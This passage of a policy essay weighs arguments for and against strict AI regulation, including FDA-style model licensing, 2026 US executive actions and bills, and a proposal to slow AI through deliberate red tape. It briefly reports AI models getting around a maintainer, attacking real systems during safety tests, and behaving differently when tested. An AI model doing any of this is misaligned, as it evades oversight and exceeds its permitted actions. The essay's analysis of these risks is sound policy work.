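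A ban also carries risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* cites estimates that regulation delayed golden rice, which contains added beta-carotene to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years. Some of the wait was technical, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much. But the deficiency blinds and kills children, so even a short delay matters.

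In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Some weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers used with the crops, a serious agricultural problem but far from ruin. Taleb and his co-authors can correctly reply that twenty years without a disaster is little evidence that a very rare one won't happen, but it's then unclear what evidence could ever satisfy them.

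Anyone who would stop AI merely because the harm might be irreversible and nobody has shown it to be safe would also have had to ban genetically modified crops. Requiring a substantial probability of disaster as well avoids this problem, because few crop scientists took global ruin seriously, whereas the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. The proposed causes of disaster also differ, since crops don't try to stop people from removing them, but Mythos 5 tried to get around a maintainer who stood in its way.

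### Particle colliders

Colliders are the hardest precedent for defenders of the exception. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn everything they touched into the same material. Opponents went to court to stop the Geneva collider and lost. Physicists reviewed the risks and found no danger, and both colliders have run without harm.

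A collider disaster would have killed everyone, including billions of people who had never heard of the experiment, and left nobody to try again. The expected benefits were also much smaller than those of AI, and did not include a cure for cancer. If those properties were enough to justify a ban, governments should have banned colliders before AI.

Physicists took reassurance from collisions that already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. The Geneva laboratory's safety group estimated that these collisions were equivalent to running the machine's whole programme about 100,000 times. The comparison had one gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay.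 Physicists answered this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray and have survived.

Even so, a small probability of disaster may be less reassuring when everyone alive is at risk. An early paper put the chance of a strangelet disaster at the Long Island collider below 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that, with 6 billion people in the world, this guaranteed only that the expected number of deaths was below 120. Few people would approve an ordinary experiment with only that assurance. Theory suggested, though, that the true risk was far below this upper limit.

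Cosmic rays have long produced collisions as energetic as those in particle colliders without destroying the planets and stars they hit, which is evidence that colliders are safe. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, for or against, because nothing in nature has created a mind far more capable than ours. The history of technology is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. The fact that no invention has killed half of humanity is better evidence, since the survivors would have recorded that.

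The simplest argument for strict AI regulation, that AI might kill everyone and we would get no second chance, proves too much. The same argument applied to particle colliders, and banning them would have been a mistake. Defenders have to add that the probability of catastrophe from AI is substantial, and most of the remaining dispute is about whether they can justify that claim.

### Pascal's mugging

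Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill 10³⁰ people in another universe unless you give him your wallet. You think the chance he's telling the truth is 1 in 10²⁰. Multiplying the two gives 10 billion expected deaths, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is smaller still, he can name a bigger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Most people conclude that something goes wrong when tiny probabilities of enormous harm decide everything, though there is no generally accepted account of what.

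*Rules for Robots* accuses people who worry about AI of pressuring policymakers with an argument that makes almost any expense look worthwhile if it slightly reduces the chance of extinction. It recommends that regulators set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed policy would solve it.

Defenders answer that their probabilities aren't tiny. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 33%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 190,000 times the upper limit on the risk from the Long Island collider. Worrying about a one in three chance of death, or even one in 263, doesn't require an unusual theory of expected value.

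The philosopher David Thorstad calls this reply a gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He argues that it is implausible to begin with that AI poses a large existential risk in the near future that people could do something about, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that implausibility. Thorstad wants a long and rigorous argument. A survey doesn't supply one, because researchers can share a mistaken guess. But people start from different assumptions, and someone who thinks it's plainly dangerous to build something cleverer than yourself won't accept that the burden of proof falls only on them.

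The Competitive Enterprise Institute puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate before any harm occurs. But it accepts strict oversight when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. It considers such cases the strongest case for restricting AI. This free-market think tank therefore agrees, at least roughly, with the people it criticises about when an exception is justified, and disagrees mainly about whether superintelligence meets the conditions.

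### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that anyone can estimate the risk. He argues that the effects of AI are as unforeseeable as those of the printing press and fossil fuels were. In his view, destruction is easier to describe than the many complicated ways in which society might avoid it, so arguing about the future for long enough makes people pessimistic. He regards extinction as one distant possibility among many and thinks that society should "take the plunge".

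Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it would do, and this wouldn't make anyone feel safe.

Cowen might mean, according to Alexander, that disasters on this scale are so rare that people should assume a low risk until someone gives them a strong reason not to. But the answer depends on what they count. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons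 requires an argument, and Alexander says that Cowen doesn't give one.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander answers that the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and that anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, but adding to the list doesn't make the alien ship safer. He also won't treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it. He recalls that early in 2020 doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, and took that as a reason to relax.

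Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make AI safe, but it doesn't support his 33% estimate either. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't derive the number in the essay. A more modest version of Cowen's argument also still holds. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, officials can't easily foresee the effects of their own rules, so a rule meant to reduce the risk might increase it. That is a reason to prefer policies that people can correct, such as disclosure, over a licensing system that depends on officials predicting which models are dangerous.

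### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind most of these estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed the world. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

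Part of their case is that new AI capabilities affect the economy slowly, because companies must first build products around them, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They don't claim that this delay protects anyone from criminals, who can misuse a model without going through those steps. The risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

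The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not of danger. He argued that AI has abnormal risks, unknown even to its developers, which might compel governments to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these criteria it meets:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet demonstrated.
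2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It avoids the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

More extraordinary interventions need better justification. A disclosure law like California's meets these criteria fairly well, since legislators passed it and it leaves companies free to release their models. Licensing meets the first criterion, and it meets the second in cases of misuse. MIRI's treaty would be far more restrictive, though governments could ratify it in the ordinary way.

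The second criterion works much better for misuse than for the danger Yudkowsky fears. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the developer is only indirectly responsible. If the model breaks in on its own initiative while trying to finish a task, no criminal is involved, so restricting the developer means restricting the party that caused the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan add two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Both cases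 are evidence against making exceptions carelessly, but they are weaker evidence against an exception for extinction risk, because nobody thought encryption could cause extinction.

Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred defence is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Programmers responded to computer worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving how they repaired it. They also made powerful tools for finding flaws freely available, and defenders used them too. During this transition, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might have reduced the damage. They now want government help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

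They think restrictions would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. This is a strong objection to rules that cover only one country's companies, but a weaker one to a worldwide limit on training, under which nobody would build the more capable model. Resilience also has a limit, since nobody can recover from a disaster that kills everyone.

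In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan sharpened the disagreement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which groups people by how seriously they take AI's power and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. They say that many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and expect rapid progress.

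They share some of the libertarians' impatience with ordinary regulation but don't make the same exception for AI. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and want to know how drug testing could become faster.

### What evidence would help

The two sides make different predictions about AI research. If AI can improve itself without much human help, people may have little time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If agents keep failing while their scores on checkable tasks rise, the normal view becomes more plausible. If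 agents start producing research that experts accept and laboratories use, the case for an exception becomes much stronger.

Evidence on whether repairs last would also help. The normal view would gain support if developers corrected a fault in one model and it didn't return in more capable ones, and if defenders repaired software faster than attackers could exploit it. Faults that return despite training, or that models hide from testers, would support the exception. The clearest warning would be a model that people failed to switch off but that was still too weak to do much damage.

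Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is safe and that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After five years without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 37%. But if the danger begins only when AI passes a level of ability it hasn't reached, those five years are almost no evidence of safety. Biologists gaining experience with gene splicing didn't face quite this problem, because the technique wasn't becoming more capable of deceiving them.

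The table compares AI with the other things critics of regulation argue about. Pathogen research comes closest to superintelligence. A collider would score as badly as superintelligence in every column, so the table can show why a disaster would be unusually bad but not how likely it is.

| | Do those at risk consent? | Is the harm bounded? | Can people reverse it? | Can they learn from a failure? |
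|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Mostly | Yes, mainly to patients | Partly; doctors can stop prescribing | Yes |
| Housing | Residents do, neighbours often don't | Yes | Mostly, at a price | Yes |
| Reactors | Neighbours don't | Yes, mostly to a region | Partly; land can stay contaminated for decades | Yes |
| Pathogen research | No | Only loosely; over a billion might die | Not once a virus has spread widely | Yes, but perhaps after a pandemic |
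| Modified crops | Shoppers can if food has labels; neighbouring farmers can't | Probably, though Taleb disagrees | Mostly; some genes may persist in wild plants | Yes |
| AI so far | Users do, bystanders don't | Yes | Mostly, but nobody can recall a model that others have copied | Yes, if someone notices |
| Superintelligence, if the fears are right | No | No | No | Perhaps not |

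## Licensing AI models like drugs

One popular proposal for regulating AI is to approve models the way the FDA approves drugs. This is awkward for anyone who wants an exception for AI but thinks drug approval causes more deaths than it prevents. Whatever the FDA's record, copying it might also fail because an AI model is much harder to test than a pill.

### How approval would work

"An FDA for AI" could mean almost any system in which companies need permission. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines it more narrowly as a system in which the regulator makes a company run experiments on a new product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. A licence that requires only a fee and a form doesn't meet this definition. He thinks the main costs come from the experiments, not from the agency's decision.

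For AI, the process would probably go roughly like this:

1. A law sets a threshold, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test of hacking ability. Models below it need no approval.
2. The developer registers any model that will cross the threshold and explains how it will stop people from stealing it.
3. The developer submits evidence, including tests for dangerous abilities and the results of paying people to attack the model's safeguards.
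4. Government staff or independent auditors repeat the most important tests.
5. The agency approves the model, rejects it or sets conditions. It might allow training but not release, or release to banks but not to the public.
6. After release, the developer reports accidents, and the agency can order it to change or withdraw the model.

Withdrawing an AI model could be easier than withdrawing a drug. If customers reach a model through the company's servers, the company can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas a recalled drug stays in people's bathroom cabinets. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights the public has downloaded. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

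Monitoring after approval has a poor record even in medicine. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. An AI company would have replaced its model many times in that time.

### Who has proposed it

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed this kind of agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), about five years before ChatGPT. He wanted to stop companies from selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. He didn't think lawsuits and criminal law could handle the problems such algorithms would cause.

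In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, made the comparison to the FDA, though libertarian writers soon reported that Altman wanted an FDA for AI. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly including licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that models be "safe before sale".

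In 2024, the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the power of large technology companies, published a longer study of the FDA's lessons for AI. One lesson was that an agency that can keep products off the market can make companies produce information that nobody would otherwise have. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also argued for the drug model in the magazine *Noema*.

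An effective altruist who commented on AI Now's study objected that it ignored whether the FDA works. This is fair, because an agency that copied the FDA's methods might also copy its mistakes. Carpenter also leaves the question out, but says it is beyond the scope of his essay. AI Now isn't contradicting itself, since it never called for a weaker FDA. Someone who does want a weaker FDA can't rely on either work to show that the same system would do better with AI.

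### How a model differs from a drug

Approval works for drugs partly because hospitals, insurers, patent law and a century of medical research support it. Carpenter lists what the FDA can take for granted, and much of it is missing for AI:

| What the regulator needs | Drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | The molecule stays the same | Developers update models, and customers can retrain them |
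| A responsible company | One company applies for approval | A few developers, but a huge number of businesses that adapt their models |
| A list of possible harms | Doctors know most of them | The worst ones have never happened |
| Results that apply to later users | Trial patients resemble later patients | Users try things that no tester thought of |
| Time | Trials take years | Leading companies release models weeks apart |
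| Development it can see | Companies register their trials | Large training runs use a lot of chips and power, but small ones are easy to hide |

It's hard to define what the agency would be approving. Someone who alters a drug molecule has made a new drug, which needs its own approval. But people can cheaply alter an AI model by training a small set of extra numbers that change its behaviour. If every altered version needed approval, the agency would have too many to inspect carefully. If only the original needed approval, a customer could remove its safeguards afterwards. Carpenter suggests a standard set of tests that the agency could adapt to new versions.

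Drug trials also provide better statistical evidence of safety than tests of AI models do. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that it happens to fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without deceiving anyone, its developer can draw the same conclusion only about similar tasks. And at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day would deceive someone 100,000 times a day.

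AI testing may be closer to the stress tests that regulators give banks, which check whether a bank would survive a crisis. But Carpenter doesn't know of any financial regulator that requires such a test before a company may release a product. Stress tests also depend on somebody thinking of the right crisis. He therefore wants people and AI models to write detailed accounts of disasters that haven't happened yet, so that regulators don't assume the worst past accident is the worst possible one. He adds that a regulator shouldn't impose the strictest rule just because somebody has imagined the end of the world. Doing so would have stopped particle colliders, which some people feared would destroy the Earth.

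The quality of the tests matters more than how strict the agency wants to be. Suppose it reviews 100 models, one of them dangerous, and its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. On average it rejects 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, which lowers the share of dangerous models from 1% of those submitted to about 0.2% of those approved. If dangerous models can recognise the tests and are caught only 20% of the time, the agency still rejects 9.9 safe models, but the share falls only to about 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but AISI has found that models may behave differently in tests, so the second case is a real possibility.

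Carpenter concludes that approval is most practical when a few companies build models at great expense, regulators can detect the work from the computing power it uses, and testers agree on what to measure. It is likely to fail if many small developers can produce dangerous models, if models start to build other models, or if nobody can list the harms. He would begin with lighter rules, such as requiring developers to register their models and report accidents, and let the agency learn from the results. A later version of the essay, which he wrote with Carson Ezell in 2024, reaches much the same view. Both versions predate the 2026 incidents, which have given testers a few real accidents to study.

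Learning from lighter rules takes time, though. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter recognises that learning gradually is a problem if one of the worst outcomes happens first.

### Harm before approval

A drug can't hurt anyone while it sits in a laboratory, so it makes sense to regulate it when people are about to take it. That is why a company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, as well as to sell it. An AI system that needed approval only before release could do harm much earlier. Its developer might use it to write code or run experiments, a thief might copy it, or it might attack real computer systems during a safety test, as models did in 2026.

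Rejecting an AI model also protects people less than rejecting a drug does. When a drug fails its trials, the company shelves it, and there is little danger that anyone will misuse it. Carpenter points out that little besides strong cybersecurity would stop someone from stealing a rejected AI model and using it. The developer would also still have the model, and would be tempted to use it internally to build the next one.

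The agency could instead require approval before training, but it would then have no model to test and would have to judge the company's security, its containment plans, and predictions based on smaller models. This is more like licensing a reactor before construction than approving a drug. The approach also depends on those predictions being right about a more capable system, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt anyone can ensure. MIRI's treaty avoids the problem by banning training above a fixed amount of computing power, whatever the developer predicts.

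### The United States in 2026

The Trump administration had opposed strict AI rules, but it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies should have to prove such models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug".

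The administration didn't go that far. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

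The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

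The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short. Writers at Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had still started to build a government test for deciding when a model is dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

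Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could stop a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which Altman said the government had requested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay the Foundation for American Innovation published that day, called the system involuntary approval in practice.

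In early July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Three days after that article, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one exemption, for lower-cost "open" models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But the document was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

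At the end of that month, six companies signed a commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this as self-regulation.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that nobody outside it knew which models it covered. He had made the case at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that after the government had taken one company's models off the market, no other company could treat the government's requests as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation is well to the right of Conner's progressive think tank, so this isn't only a complaint from the president's opponents.

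Conner is probably right that the government could block a release in practice. But the arrangement lacked much of what makes the FDA's approval informative. As far as the public can tell, no law specified which experiments a company had to run or what result would be good enough. The government had a veto, which is the part of drug regulation that libertarians like least, but no published standards for using it.

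It's also unclear who would do the testing in a permanent system. In November, the Associated Press reported that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. For comparison, Carpenter notes that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

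### The bills in Congress

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

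| Proposal | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Meeting government standards before release or internal use |

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval. The SAFE AI Act does more to address harm before release, because it covers internal use and would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim notes that such a limit could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

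Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The standards legislators wrote would then apply to models very different from the ones they had in mind.

The companies' voluntary commitments now have deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

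### Libertarian objections

Soon after Altman's testimony in 2023, *Reason* magazine and the free-market technology analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson objected to an FDA for AI. Such critics expect licences to slow innovation and protect the companies that can afford them. Most would rather rely on existing law, including lawsuits, and on companies regulating themselves.

Carpenter answers that approval and lawsuits can operate together, as they do in medicine, but that doesn't show that AI needs both. The better reason for adding approval is that no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A libertarian could therefore accept licensing for the few models that might cause one and leave everything else to the courts.

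Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the objection about competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework, and that groups on both left and right wanted it published. A high threshold for licensing would spare small developers the expense, but a cheap model could later become dangerous while remaining exempt. The problem is harder to solve if, as Carpenter argues, approval is more practical when there are few companies to watch. A regulator might therefore be comfortable with the concentrated industry that libertarians fear it would create.

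Others fear what a government would demand in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use its control over a company's revenue to extract concessions and restrict speech. Conner, writing from the left, has a similar worry and imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election. He wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, make the government disclose them, and let companies challenge them in court. The Atlantic Council, in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, also wants a law that would bind later administrations. These protections would answer much of the objection, but the system in place in 2026 did not include them.

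Licensing could also help foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits on releases threaten to slow American companies and give Chinese ones an advantage. A short review would give up little of a lead, but one as long as a drug trial could give up all of it. At METR's rate, the tasks that the best models can complete become about 20% longer in 30 days and about ten times longer in a year.

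A critic of the FDA could, with little inconsistency, support a form of licensing that gives trusted users access to an AI model first. Alexander wants to let leading specialists prescribe a promising drug before ordinary doctors can, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was similar. Early access for trusted partners makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because they can repair their software before criminals get the same tool. Early access would not protect against a model that was dangerous as soon as its developer switched it on.

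## Slowing AI with deliberate red tape

One unusual argument for regulating AI accepts most of the libertarian complaint that regulators obstruct useful work, whatever Congress meant them to do. If the FDA delays good drugs and zoning boards prevent new homes, an AI agency of ordinary quality would probably delay superintelligence. Unlike a licensing system, this approach doesn't require officials to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

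### Bad rules on purpose

One person who proposed in 2022 to slow AI with deliberate red tape considered a career in lobbying for it. They believed that alignment research had failed and that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, so they argued that gaining time was the only worthwhile goal left.

People who draft regulations usually try hard to avoid mistakes. A badly worded drug law might make it illegal to sell insulin, and a building code that is slightly too strict can leave poor people without homes. Most such mistakes obstruct the activity being regulated, so they would be useful for slowing AI. Under the proposal, AI regulation would therefore include vague wording, favours to special interests, and wide powers for officials and judges. It would also cover trivial concerns, because employees at an AI company who spend one day a week in meetings about discrimination have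 one day less for building superintelligence.

Such a law might also be easier to pass, because someone who wants only delay can give every faction the rules it asks for, such as rules on racial bias for Democrats and rules on gender for Republicans. Legislators who regulate gas drilling, by contrast, have to weigh clean water against cheap fuel.

Under a more detailed plan from about the same time, a government committee on AI bias and public welfare would have to approve every new model before release. Universities would check AI papers for possible harm before publication, and would add a requirement each time something embarrassing happened. Campaigners would put on national television the family of a man who lost his job to AI and then died from drug use. The plan cites housing as a reason to think this could work, because a few thousand residents have made homes scarce by turning up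 at council meetings.

One objection is that officials who can't recognise a dangerous model will approve it. The proposal relies on officials saying no when they are unsure. Alexander describes FDA officials as doing this, but they fear blame for deaths that people can see. Officials at an AI agency might not feel that pressure until after the first disaster.

The 2022 proposal included a guess that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would have at least a 5% chance of stopping artificial general intelligence indefinitely. No calculation supports the figure. A 5% chance would be an enormous gain to someone who thinks extinction is almost certain. But for someone who puts the risk at 10%, it lowers the chance of extinction by only half a percentage point, and if AI is stopped, people never get its cures. If AI isn't stopped, it is still delayed for an unknown length of time. Deliberately bad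 regulation therefore makes sense mainly to people who are extremely pessimistic about AI.

### Technologies that people have slowed

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that slowing AI is possible, an idea that many people who fear AI once dismissed. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have held back, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering. One of her medical examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

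She also thinks the economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

Grace tentatively thinks slowing AI is probably worthwhile, but she does not ask for stupid laws. Her suggestions include persuading researchers and funders, getting laboratories to agree on when to pause, and limiting the supply of chips.

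The drug industry is evidence that governments can slow technology. Perhaps people don't think of it as slow because they have never seen it move faster. Even if the delay is only a side effect of the FDA's work to make drugs safe, the same side effect would be enough to slow AI.

A better reply from critics is that AI combines three problems that no technology on Grace's list had together. Scientists don't agree that AI threatens human survival, stopping it would mean giving up a great deal of money, and the world would have to act together and fast. Grace's defenders answer that scientific opinion can change, and that voters may accept losing future products more easily than products they already use. Both points are reasonable, but most of the examples on the list took decades, and the officials who caused the delays were usually trying to do something else. The examples are good evidence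 that rules can slow a technology, but much weaker evidence that someone could deliberately slow one within a few years.

### Safety research and compliance costs

Slowing AI helps only if it slows dangerous work more than it slows safety work. Suppose companies would build superintelligence in ten years, while researchers need fifteen to learn how to align it. If rules halve the companies' speed, building it takes twenty years, and the researchers finish first if they keep more than three quarters of their present speed. If the rules halve the researchers' speed too, they need thirty years, and the companies still build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

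Critics fear that red tape would burden safety researchers more than large AI companies. A rule that costs every organisation $20 million a year would hardly trouble Google, but by Alexander's guesses that sum equals the combined budgets of METR and Apollo Research. Congress could exempt alignment research, but a court might read the exemption so narrowly that a researcher needed a permit to run an experiment. The law could then make MIRI's work illegal, while Google could continue because it has lawyers to handle the paperwork.

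Supporters answer that regulators usually step in when a product might hurt customers, and a small research group has no product. This is fair for an agency like the FDA, but the proposal would give officials vague categories and arbitrary powers, so its supporters can't promise that officials will regulate only products. Many safety researchers also need to experiment on the most capable models, so they depend on the companies the rules are meant to obstruct.

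Another reply is that if big companies capture the agency and use it to drive out small rivals, the few that remain will find it easier to agree to slow down. They might, but a few companies can still race each other as hard as many would.

### Careful developers lose ground

If American rules slow American companies, a less careful developer abroad may finish first. Something similar can happen within a country when campaigners persuade only the most conscientious companies to hold back. Grace replies that people assume there is a race without checking whether anyone would want to win it.

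In one of her games, two countries each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1. If only one country builds, it takes 10 from the other. But if either builds, there is also a chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each of them 10. Grace works this out for a 50% chance of destruction, and the same payoffs give a result for every other chance:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice for each country |
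|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other does |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other does |

She made up the payoffs, and the loss from human extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss is set at 1,000 instead of 10, the first boundary falls from 45% to about 0.9%, so two countries that trust each other should both refrain even when the risk is quite small. The second boundary stays at 90%, because refusing to build does little for a country whose rival builds anyway. On these assumptions, the game supports an agreement much better than it supports one country restricting its own companies.

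In a more elaborate model, she finds a case in which a country should concentrate on safety even though its rival is racing. In this case, AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the country is certain to lose the race if it concentrates on safety. It should still do so because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. American red tape has no such benefit because it doesn't make Chinese models safer.

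The 2022 proposal answers concerns about China by arguing that a delay of even a few years would be valuable if the alternative is extinction, and that governments tend to copy one another's regulations. Critics point out that the United States never adopted a national version of Europe's privacy law, although California passed something similar. They also expect researchers to move to whichever country lets them work. Grace has some evidence for imitation, because countries with very different cultures have become cautious about the same technologies without a treaty. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

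### When the rules end

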